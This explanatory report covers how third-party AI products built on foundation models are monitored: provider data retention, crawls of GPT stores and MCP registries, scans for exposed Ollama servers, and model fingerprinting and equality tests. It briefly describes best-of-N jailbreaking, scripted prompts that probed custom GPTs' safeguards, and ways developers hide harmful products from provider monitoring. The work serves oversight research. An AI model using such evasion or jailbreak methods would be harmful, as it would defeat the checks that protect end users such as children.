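# Methods for monitoring what third-party products built on foundation models actually do

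## Who can see what when a product runs on another company's model

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. Few companies train one, and many more pay to use one that another company trained and serves. The firm behind a talking toy, companion app, customer-service bot or software agent often writes its own software around such a model. The provider is the company that trains the model and sells or gives access to it. The downstream developer is the company or person who builds the product, and the end user is whoever uses it. The developer's software sends requests to the model and gets answers through an API, an interface for programs.

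Providers, regulators, researchers and journalists all try to find out what these products do once people use them. They crawl app stores, buy AI toys and talk to them, publish usage statistics, sort conversations into topics, run classifiers over API traffic, enforce contract terms and collect incident reports. None of them sees the whole product. A provider can have the full text of a conversation without knowing that one of the speakers was a toy, while a parent who listens to the toy all day may not know which model it uses.

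### One request, there and back

When a six-year-old asks a plush bear why the moon follows the car, the bear records the question and sends the audio to a server that the toy maker runs or rents. The toy maker then has a recording of the child's voice and, usually, the account of the parent who set up the toy. A contractor may have the recording too. *You've Got A Friend In Me* (2025), an article drawing on research by the consumer group PIRG, describes toy companies that use outside firms for transcription. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews children's media, found that some AI toys collect recordings, transcripts and behavioural patterns, and that this data often goes to third parties.

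The server then turns the transcript into a request. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the developer's software has to send the context every time. That context consists of a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions (be a friendly bear, keep answers short), and some of the conversation so far. The amount of conversation sent varies. In ToyTalk, the research system behind *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), the model receives the twelve most recent messages (six exchanges) and a running summary of everything earlier, written by a language model. Someone who opened a single logged request from such a system would see six exchanges word for word and the earlier conversation only in summary.

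If anyone keeps a fuller record, it is probably the toy maker, and that record can be large. One such company, Bondu, exposed more than 50,000 chat transcripts through a web portal, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up*.

When a child uses a toy that runs on another company's model, the provider receives the request under the toy developer's account. It can see the account details, the system prompt, the text and the list of tools that the model may call, but not the child's name or age unless the developer supplies them or the child mentions them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier", a hashed username or email address that marks one end user. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes an optional profile that can represent an individual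 end user or a company to which the developer resells the model. Both methods depend on what the developer declares. An honest developer has a reason to identify users, since the provider can then act against one abusive user without affecting the others, but a dishonest developer can leave the field blank.

The answer goes back to the toy maker's server, which turns it into speech. In an agent, the answer may also contain a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something, such as send an email, open a web page or run a command. The developer's own machine often carries out the request. Anthropic's browser tool works this way, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* specifies that the company does not run the browser actions itself. The provider therefore has the instruction and whatever result the developer's software reports in the next request, and it has to trust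 that report. The bear's real-world effect is what the child does next, which only people in the room can observe.

It can be hard for a provider to match a product to an account. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the toy maker Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. OpenAI was investigating whether the company's traffic ran over its API. Alilo could have bought access through a reseller or a cloud platform, used an account in another name, or used some other model, and a search by domain name cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

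### What the provider keeps, and for how long

A provider can run automated checks on a request as it passes, but investigating a complaint or noticing a pattern across many requests requires stored text. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers from its API in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a period of 55 days for the Gemini API. Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default for most of its models, though it may keep a flagged session for up to two years. However, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, a help page from June 2026, gives the default as deletion within 30 days and adds that Anthropic can keep the classifiers' scores for flagged chats for seven years.

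Many business customers want the provider to keep less of their data. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. The provider still checks each request as it passes, and the term has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic may still keep flagged sessions. But the provider loses the ability to compare one request with the next. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic argues there that espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

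Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their data retention terms in 2026. Since June, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, on every platform that offers them. It then softened the rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers, to be followed by a scheme in which the stored data can sit in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI went further in that direction. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across stored conversations and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. To check whether an alert was right, staff must ask the customer to share the text, which is reasonable when a hospital's software has set off a false alarm but much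 less useful when the customer is the one doing harm. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a given model and customer where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### Clouds, routers and open weights

When a developer reaches a model through an intermediary (a cloud platform, reseller or routing service), the intermediary often sees the prompts and answers instead of the provider. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Foundry platform and states that prompts and answers there are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft runs the abuse checks, and its employees read flagged text where necessary. Similarly, under the October 2026 terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS does not share the data it retains from Bedrock, Amazon's platform, with the companies that made the models.

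Which company handles a product's data depends on which version of a service the developer bought. Anthropic is the data processor for "Claude Platform on AWS", while Amazon is the data processor for Claude on Bedrock, so two toy makers could buy the same model through the same cloud company and have different firms handling their traffic. The terms also change quickly and sometimes conflict. In June, AWS's *Data retention* required Bedrock customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 to let AWS share their data with Anthropic, but the October terms no longer require this. Google still listed such sharing as a condition for Fable 5 on its cloud in November, while Anthropic wrote that the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. An investigator who wants to know who held a particular conversation would need the contract in force at the time.

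A routing service gives developers one account for many providers' models. OpenRouter, a large one, does not store prompts unless the customer opts in or the content may be child abuse material. It does store metadata, such as the length and speed of each request, and it sorts a small sample of prompts by topic. If a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash. If the developer has supplied no identifiers, all of the developer's users appear to the provider as one user, and a block that one of them triggers can affect them all. The provider applies its own data retention terms.

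Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its provider may not see how it is used at all. A developer who runs the model on its own machines sends no data to anyone else and keeps the only logs. Outsiders can still buy the product or scan the internet for model servers left exposed. If the model runs on another company's cloud, that company could monitor its use, but Bedrock's retention rule for OpenAI's models exempts OpenAI's open-weight models.

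| Route to the model | Default storage of text | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, direct | All, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Gemini models, direct | All, 55 days | Google |
| Most Claude models, direct | None, but flagged sessions up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, direct | All, at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS |
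| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All, up to 30 days | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | A sample, after signs of abuse | Microsoft |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days; none for customers with a master agreement | Google |
| Claude Fable or GPT Astra on Google Cloud | All, up to 30 days | Google |
| Most models through OpenRouter | Metadata only at the router; the provider's terms upstream | OpenRouter and the provider |
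| Open-weight model on own machines | Whatever the developer logs | The developer |

### Three ways for a product to do harm

A harmful end user misuses an ordinary product, for instance by getting a shop's customer-service bot to write phishing emails. The evidence is in the text of the requests, so the provider, using classifiers, or the developer, using its own logs, has a fair chance of catching the misuse. The account holder is the developer, who is innocent, so identifiers for individual users are especially important for tracing the misuse to the person responsible.

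A developer may build a product to do harm, such as a fake investment adviser. The system prompt or a pattern across the whole account may reveal this to the provider. But the developer controls everything the provider receives, and can write a bland system prompt, spread its traffic over several accounts or switch to an open-weight model. Checking who opens an account may help, as may searching for such products where they advertise.

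Of the three, the well-meaning developer whose product fails is the hardest for the provider to catch. One example is the Kumma teddy bear, whose faults testers found by using it as a customer would. Nobody in the conversation means any harm, so a classifier that looks for malicious requests finds none. A classifier that checks the answers might do better, but an answer about matches or medicines can be fine for an adult and wrong for a six-year-old, and the provider may not know which of them is listening. Buying the product and testing it gets around that problem, as does a complaint from a parent, though the complaint comes later.

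### Yardsticks

The methods can be compared on five measures. The first, coverage, is the share of products, or of their use, that a method can observe. These two shares can differ greatly because a few popular products may account for most of the use. Coverage does not measure how well a method detects violations, since a provider may scan all of its direct traffic and still miss most of the violations in it.

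Detail is how much a method reveals about each case, from a count of requests to the full conversation and its outcome.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, and it falls quickly as violations become rarer. Suppose 100 conversations in a million break the rules, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8 per cent. Someone then has to either review the roughly 1,000 false flags or act on them without review.

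That reading is part of the cost, along with computing, test purchases and the privacy of people who did nothing wrong.

Detection delay is the time from when a harmful use starts to when a method first detects it. If the delay is longer than a provider's retention period, the provider may no longer have the text. For example, if a parent complains six weeks after a bad conversation that nothing flagged at the time, OpenAI will normally have deleted the text from its logs, while Google would still have it if the product called the Gemini API directly.

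### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, is the widest survey of the difficulties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The report lists practitioners' concerns but does not measure how common each problem is, and the workshops took place a year before the retention changes of summer 2026.

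The catalogue has six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and of high quality?
- security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow laws, standards and guidelines?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

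A harmful end user falls under security, while the failing toy falls somewhere between functionality and human factors. On human factors, participants complained that they knew too little about who uses a system, and one said that the presence of children or elderly people "changes the stakes".

Several of the gaps concern downstream products. One participant said of third-party applications, "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Participants also said that many organisations do not monitor for breaches of their terms of service, even where people fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material. Logs are often spread across several systems. The toy bear's logs, for example, would be split between a transcription firm, a toy maker, and perhaps a router and a provider. Pooling logs is hard because they may contain personal data and because privacy promises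 to business customers can forbid it. Several participants said thorough monitoring was too expensive for some organisations to bother with. Participants also worried about the downstream effects of open-weight models. One said the web has no standard that would let an outsider find out whether a site uses AI, or which model it uses.

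## Finding the products by crawling stores, registries and the open internet

Outsiders have no standard way to tell which sites and apps use AI, so anyone who wants a list has to compile one. This is usually done with a crawler, a program that visits the pages of an app store or directory and saves what it finds. Researchers have crawled stores for custom chatbots and registries of tools for AI agents, and scanned the internet for servers that run open-weight models. A crawl can find a product before anyone has complained about it or even used it. But it mostly collects what developers publish, which reveals little about the conversations users then have with the product.

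### How a crawl works

A crawl starts from a seed list of places likely to mention the products. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, needed one in May 2024 because OpenAI offered no way to download the catalogue of its GPT Store. The store holds custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and tools. Starting from developer forums, the researchers found 13 sources that indexed GPTs, nearly all run by third parties. They wrote a crawler for each source to page through the site and collect links.

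Each link contains the GPT's identifier. The researchers sent each identifier to OpenAI's servers and got back the GPT's manifest, a file with its description and tools, or an error if the GPT was not public. They also used the identifiers to remove duplicates, which reduced about 151,000 entries from the 13 sources to about 119,000 different GPTs.

Where products have no shared identifier, removing duplicates takes more judgement. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, crawled 17 marketplaces for MCP servers, programs that give AI agents access to outside tools. They treated two listings as the same project if both led to the same code repository. Of 414,733 listings, 368,754 had a usable repository, and these belonged to 124,267 projects. One Chinese marketplace supplied 134,905 of the usable listings,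 more than the total number of projects. This rule can undercount servers when one repository holds several, and overcount them when a developer copies someone else's code into a new repository.

Counting the products in a directory is more reliable than using its advertised total. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added up the GPTs in each category of GPTs Hunter, a third-party directory, and got 323,000, while its home page advertised 507,000.

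Researchers seldom publish what a crawl costs, but some report how long they waited between requests. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, waited 30 to 60 seconds to avoid burdening the sites. At that pace, fetching the detail pages of the 52,539 servers they took from four of their registries would take 18 to 36 days one page at a time, though a crawler can work on several sites at once. Some sites also limit how fast anyone may fetch pages, and because of such a limit, *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) has incomplete data for one marketplace.

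### Judging an app from its listing

Saving 100,000 listings is easier than deciding which ones describe harmful products, and the large studies of 2024 and 2025 differ considerably in how well they checked those decisions.

Wu and colleagues checked whether developers disclosed the data collected by the 4,592 Actions in their dataset. Actions are tools that send data from a GPT to an outside service, and each has a specification that describes the data it asks for. A language model sorted these descriptions into 145 types of data and compared them with the Action's privacy policy. Only 5.8 per cent of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1 per cent had one that collected passwords, API keys or other credentials, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. Some of the recurring privacy policies were empty pages, copies of OpenAI's own policy or a one-pixel tracking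 image.

Three reviewers checked 2,013 of the sorted descriptions and found that about 92 per cent had the right data type. Two reviewers checked the policy comparison for 113 Actions and found that about 87 per cent of the reported mismatches were real and that the model had missed very few. That precision is good enough for a claim about the store as a whole, but someone would still have to read the policy before accusing a particular developer, because roughly one accusation in eight would be wrong. The researchers worked from what data an Action asks for and did not observe what it receives.

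Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, covered far more apps but checked much less. Over five months they gathered 786,036 apps from six stores, including the GPT Store, Poe, FlowGPT and Character.AI. Their main tests needed an app's instructions (its system prompt), which they could get for only 57,317 apps, or 7 per cent.

Both the public description and the instructions were available for 42,892 apps. A small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, scored how well the two matched on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 15,146 apps whose descriptions were counted as misleading are those that scored below 0.6. Some were plainly deceptive, such as a FlowGPT app that advertised itself as "the most secure AI source" while its instructions contained code for malware. But many low scores came from missing information or mismatched details, which can result from carelessness as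 easily as from dishonesty.

The study's best-known figure needs more caution. Its abstract reports that 15,996 apps "generated harmful content", but the researchers examined only the apps' instructions, not their output. A model scored each set of instructions in 14 categories, a program searched the text for words from a list of 31,783 terms, and an app counted if both flagged it. The most frequently matched terms included "love", "power" and "fight". FlowGPT, a store that requires developers to label adult content, supplied 13,562 of the 15,996 apps. Developers had openly given that label to about 8,900 of the flagged apps, more than half of those the study classed as having "malicious intent".

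Both methods flagged 15,996 apps, about half of the 31,494 that at least one of them flagged. Hou and colleagues take this agreement as a sign of robustness, but both methods could mistake erotic fiction for malicious content. The manual review that the paper describes for this step covered ten cases that the model had failed to score, so the precision of the 15,996 is unknown. The researchers picked out suspicious apps by keyword, prompted them and examined the answers. These tests better support a much smaller figure of 616 apps, which produced malware, phishing emails or similar material.

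*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) also relied on the products' answers. The researchers took a 5 per cent sample from an earlier crawl of 349,000 GPTs and sent the sampled GPTs scripted prompts meant to get around their safeguards. They report that more than 95 per cent of 14,904 GPTs lacked adequate protection, but their counts and percentages for each category imply that they tested about 4,650. They marked each answer as vulnerable or not, and they don't mention any human check of the marks in their account of the method. The test also measures what a hostile user could extract, so a GPT that fails it, such as a recipe assistant, may never harm its ordinary users.

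### Registries of agent tools

From 2025 on, researchers also ran large-scale crawls of registries of servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server gives an agent one or more tools, for example to send an email through Gmail or query a database, and anyone can publish a server. Most servers are components of products, so a registry shows what developers can equip an agent to do, but not which agents actually do it.

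Counts of MCP servers have grown quickly. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries but counted only 8,656 as valid, because the rest were abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable. Li and Gao found 67,057 servers in six registries in the summer of 2025, and Tang and colleagues had 368,754 usable listings in 2026. Some of that growth comes from searching more places and from different rules about what counts as valid. A crawl of a single registry can miss thousands of servers. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three registries and found 3,494 servers listed only on MCP.so and 862 listed on all three.

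A crawler also needs a way to identify MCP servers. The software repository npm has no category for MCP, so Li and Gao searched package names for "mcp" and kept only the packages that depended on a known MCP library. A search by name alone would have included packages unrelated to agents.

For anyone who wants to know what a product does, MCP servers have a great advantage over custom GPTs, which is that most of the listed ones have public code. Tang and colleagues extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code and found that 85 per cent of them served fields other than software development, including finance and healthcare. (They kept only projects with accessible code, so closed commercial servers are missing.)

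Public code can also be used to check the accuracy of descriptions. When Wang and colleagues had a language model compare descriptions with code across 10,831 servers, it reported 931 cases of behaviour that the description did not declare and 572 cases of described behaviour that the code did not contain. Probably few of these were deliberate. The researchers attribute the mismatches to developers writing the code first and the description as an afterthought. Whatever the cause, a monitoring program that reads only descriptions will get some servers wrong.

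### Scanning for running servers

A listing may also point to a product that can't be reached. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tested 179 listed addresses of remote MCP servers, and only 76 accepted a connection.

 Scanning works from the other end and looks for services that are running, whether or not anyone has listed them.

Researchers can scan the internet by querying a search engine for internet-connected systems. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) used two of these, Shodan and FOFA, to find addresses that looked like MCP servers. It then sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept those that answered correctly. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) used FOFA to look for 15 kinds of software that people use to run models themselves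 or build on them. Confirming the candidates can shrink the list greatly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 MCP servers, whereas an outside estimate put the number of exposed servers above 21,000.

The other way is to scan internet addresses for running servers. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama has no built-in password protection and normally listens on one particular port, so the researchers tried that port on every IPv4 address (the older kind of internet address). A server that answers also returns the names of its models and its software version.

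About 13,250 addresses answered on an average day, and 152,137 did so at least once during the year, so any count of exposed servers should come with the period it covers. The number of different model names rose from 1,797 on the first day to 5,643 on the last. The most common was smollm2:135m, a model of only 271 megabytes, so many of these servers were probably experiments rather than products.

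The scan rarely reveals who runs a server or why. Xu and colleagues found no registered host name for 57 per cent of the addresses, and most of the names they did find belonged to cloud companies, hosting firms or internet providers. The results are also biased, because a scan finds only servers that outsiders can reach. Ollama installed directly on a computer accepts connections only from that computer, unless someone changes the setting or installs it in a way that opens the port. A toy maker that runs an open-weight model behind its own server, with a working firewall, would not appear in the scan.

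### What disappears between crawls

Repeating a crawl shows what has gone, and the rate differs enormously from one kind of product to another.

| Crawled | Number at the start | Gone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps in six stores | 786,036 (total collected) | 5,462 | Within five months |
| Sample of custom GPTs | 16,717 | 1,813 | About 11 months |
| Internet-facing MCP servers | 464 | 193 | About three days |
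| Exposed Ollama servers | 13,254 (daily average) | 761 (daily average) | One day |

A yearly crawl would find most custom GPTs, but a monthly scan would miss many Ollama servers because half of the addresses responded on five days or fewer. Some of those servers may have moved to a new address.

A product's disappearance from a store is weak evidence that the store has enforced its rules. Hou and colleagues thought policy violations probably explained 132 of the 5,462 removals they saw. Developers also delete or rename their own work, and the old listing can then become a risk. Of 1,379 dead links that Li and Gao found in four MCP registries, 212 pointed to GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. A stranger could register one and put new code behind a listing that someone had already checked.

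### What a listing leaves out

Many products have no public listing. In early 2024 OpenAI claimed that developers had made more than three million custom GPTs, but the largest third-party directory Su and colleagues found listed 798,000. They suggest private GPTs may explain the difference. Companies also keep private registries of agent tools, which crawlers cannot find. A shop's customer-service bot is usually on the shop's own website.

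Mobile app stores have public listings, but they mix AI products with everything else, so finding the apps that run on a foundation model means guessing from their descriptions. Searching for a library that indicates model use, which worked for npm, fails when an app sends everything to its developer's server and the server calls the model. The companion app for a talking bear might mention neither the model nor the provider, and working out which model it uses is a separate problem.

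Hidden system prompts are another gap. The 7 per cent of apps whose instructions Hou and colleagues could read are not a random sample, because on several stores the developer decides whether to publish them. On the GPT Store the researchers had to extract the instructions, which was slow because they limited their interactions to stay within OpenAI's policies. Reading the instructions is also not enough to know how a product behaves. If a toy bear's prompt is to be friendly and keep its answers short, someone still has to talk to the bear to find out what it will say about matches after an hour of play.

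Stores vary in what they reveal about use, and a scan for model servers gives no usage counts. The GPT Store publishes conversation counts, and the 14,904 GPTs in the sample that Ogundoyin and colleagues updated in February 2025 had about 18 million conversations in total. One of the Character.AI apps that Hou and colleagues flagged had more than 31 million interactions. Such counts help a monitor decide what to look at first, although developers can inflate them with automated chats.

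### Estimating what every list missed

Capture-recapture gives a rough count of the products that no list contains. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one directory lists 400 companion apps, another lists 300, and 60 apps appear in both. The first directory then has 60 of the second one's 300 apps, or 20 per cent. If the second directory is a fair sample of all companion apps, the first should have about 20 per cent of those too. Its 400 apps are then a fifth of the total:

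N ≈ (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000

Together the two directories contain 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 different apps, which leaves about 1,360 on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an app's chance of being on the other. Directories often copy from each other, which breaks the assumption. If copying raises the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate falls to 1,000, even though the actual number of apps hasn't changed.

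Popularity has the same effect even when nobody copies. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 apps are well known. The first directory lists 160 of these and 240 of the 1,800 obscure ones, and the second lists 140 well-known apps and 160 obscure ones. By chance, they would share about 112 well-known apps (160 × 140 / 200) and 21 obscure ones (240 × 160 / 1,800). With an overlap of 133, the estimate is about 900 apps (400 × 300 / 133), less than half the true number.

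The estimate can also be far too high. This happens when the two lists have very few products in common, as with a directory of Japanese apps and a directory of German ones. It also happens if the crawler fails to recognise duplicates, or if many products vanish between the first crawl and the second.

The custom GPT crawls show how large the error can be. The two biggest sources that Wu and colleagues used had 85,377 and 58,546 GPTs, and all 13 sources together had 119,543 distinct ones. The two biggest must therefore have shared at least 24,380, and estimating the total from that overlap gives at most 205,000 GPTs. But GPTZoo, a data set that Hou and colleagues used in the same year, listed 730,420. Dead entries can hardly explain the gap, because only 11 per cent of the GPTs in the later sample had vanished after 11 months. More likely, the two sources tended to include the same kinds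 of GPTs or collected them from the same places.

MCP registries probably have this problem too, since 99 per cent of the servers that Li and Gao took from four of them were on GitHub, where any registry operator can look. When lists overlap because they share a source, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence, but adding public lists will not help count a bank's internal assistant, which had no chance of appearing on any of them.

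## Identifying the model inside a product

Monitors who find a product still have to identify whose model it runs on, because a complaint achieves little until it reaches a company that can act on it. In November 2025 PIRG reported that the Kumma teddy bear had given advice on finding and lighting matches and had talked in depth about sex. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy, the bear's Singapore-based maker, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Ars Technica reported that another toymaker, Alilo, advertised its talking bunny as using GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI could find no traffic from Alilo's domain.

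### What sellers claim

A seller's own claim is the easiest evidence to get, but it is poor evidence. In March 2026, PIRG found more than 20 toys on sale online whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models, and five whose makers claimed to use Google's. Some makers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' models in one toy, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News story. The double claims may be true, since a toy can use two models, but a famous name also helps to sell a toy. Press coverage can then report the claims as facts. For example, da Costa wrote in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG had found over 20 toys "powered by OpenAI's ChatGPT".

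FoloToy kept advertising GPT-5.1 after its suspension, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, lists three possible explanations: FoloToy was lying, it had opened an account under another name, or it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. FoloToy could also have bought access from a reseller, in which case it might not know which model it was getting, because a reseller's customers see little more than the model name on a price list.

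### Network traffic and direct questions

Anyone who owns a product can record which servers it contacts. If an app calls a provider's API directly, the server's address usually identifies the provider, even though encryption hides the content. But developers have a good reason to route calls through their own servers instead, since a thief could extract an API key stored in the app. A recording of the toy bear's traffic would show only the toy maker's server.

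When outsiders can call a service's API, the reply usually includes the model's name. However, a reseller controls that field and can put any name in it (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers*).

Asking the model to identify itself is no more reliable. When Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried this with open-weight models in *LLMmap*, SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3 and Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Models usually make this mistake because their developers trained them on another model's output. A developer can also make a model give any name by adding a line to the system prompt.

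A website's owner may also be able to identify an agent's model from its behavior, without asking it anything. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes earlier work that used the actions and timings a website recorded to identify which of 14 models was driving a browsing agent.

### Comparing answers with those of known models

Fingerprinting means inferring which model a product uses from the way it answers. LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and colleagues, does this with eight questions. They searched about 50 candidates for the combination that worked best. A good question draws different answers from different models, but much the same answer from one model whatever its system prompt. "Who created you?" works well because even a wrong name helps if the model gives it consistently. Requests for dangerous instructions work because models word their refusals differently. Other useful questions ask whether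 racism is wrong or mix several languages in one sentence.

LLMmap sends eight questions to an application and converts each question and its answer into a list of numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight lists and picks the most likely model. To train it, the researchers simulated applications built on 42 models, varying the system prompt, the randomness of the answers and whether the model received extra documents. In tests with system prompts not used in training, it identified the right model 95.3 per cent of the time. With only the first three questions, its accuracy was about 90 per cent.

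Accuracy falls for models the tool was not trained on. The researchers also built a version that stores a signature for each model, so users can add new models without retraining the network. Accuracy averaged 81 per cent for models added this way. This figure is more realistic for everyday use because companies often release new models.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on its own data, makes identification harder. LLMmap's lowest accuracy among the 42 models was about 85 per cent, for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which it confused with fine-tuned versions of the same model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could trace 22 suspect models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in five cases and among the top three in 11.

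A developer can also block the most revealing answers. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced refusals and any answer that mentioned a model or its maker, identification accuracy fell by more than half, though asking different questions recovered most of the loss. A toy maker could cause the same problem by accident, for instance with a filter that replaces every refusal with "Let's talk about something else!"

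All of these applications were simulations that took and returned text. In a talking toy bear, speech recognition may garble a question that mixes three languages, and the system prompt may limit answers to a sentence or two, so LLMmap would probably do worse on a toy than in its published results.

### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether a service provides the model it claims to. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The tester needs many answers because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

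Their test compares answers character by character. Let k be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = average k within the reference answers + average k within the service's answers − 2 × average k between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers match across the sets as often as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose a prompt allows only the answers A and B. The reference model gives A 80 per cent of the time and the service gives it 50 per cent of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an answer from the service with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

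Small differences also arise by chance. To allow for this, the tester can mix the two sets, split them at random many times and recompute the MMD each time. If the original MMD exceeds nearly all of the recomputed ones, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 answers from each of the two models being compared. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for watermarked or quantised models (quantised models are stored with less precise numbers to save money). It always detected a swap for a different model, except between some members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after only one pass through 1,000 training examples.

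In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test that needs much shorter answers. They ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit with five such prompts and 50 answers to each costs between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to build a reusable reference. For the four models on which the researchers measured success in detail, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

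Both tests require the product and the reference model to run with the same system prompt and settings. A tester can arrange this for a service that sells plain access to a model, but not for a toy bear whose system prompt is secret. Either test could therefore reject the bear's answers even if the toy maker had told the truth about the model. Miao and colleagues found that minor configuration changes triggered a rejection for some models. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that serving hardware and software also leave detectable traces in the text. For a finished product, equality tests are better suited to comparing its current answers with last month's.

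### Several models, and models that change

A developer may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. LLMmap's eight questions could then reach both models, and its best match might be neither of them.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues simulated partial substitution by mixing answers from official models with answers from cheaper ones. Their test always detected the substitution when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra. When the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, the test caught 4 per cent of cases where Luna supplied a quarter of the answers and 78 per cent where it supplied half. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose their questions using the same substitutes.

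Miao and colleagues' method lets a tester estimate what share of a service's answers comes from each model. Suppose the advertised model picks the number 7 in 60 per cent of its answers, a known substitute does in 20 per cent, and the service does in 50 per cent. The substitute then supplies about a quarter of the service's answers, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. The calculation fails if the reseller recognises test questions and sends them all to the advertised model.

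A stored fingerprint also goes out of date when a company changes a model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one company) every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The study had no list of true changes to check against, so it counted only very large jumps. Its method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which some APIs don't return. It scored 0.915 at detecting small changes, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitoring an endpoint for a year cost an estimated $0.14 with this method and $146 with model equality testing.

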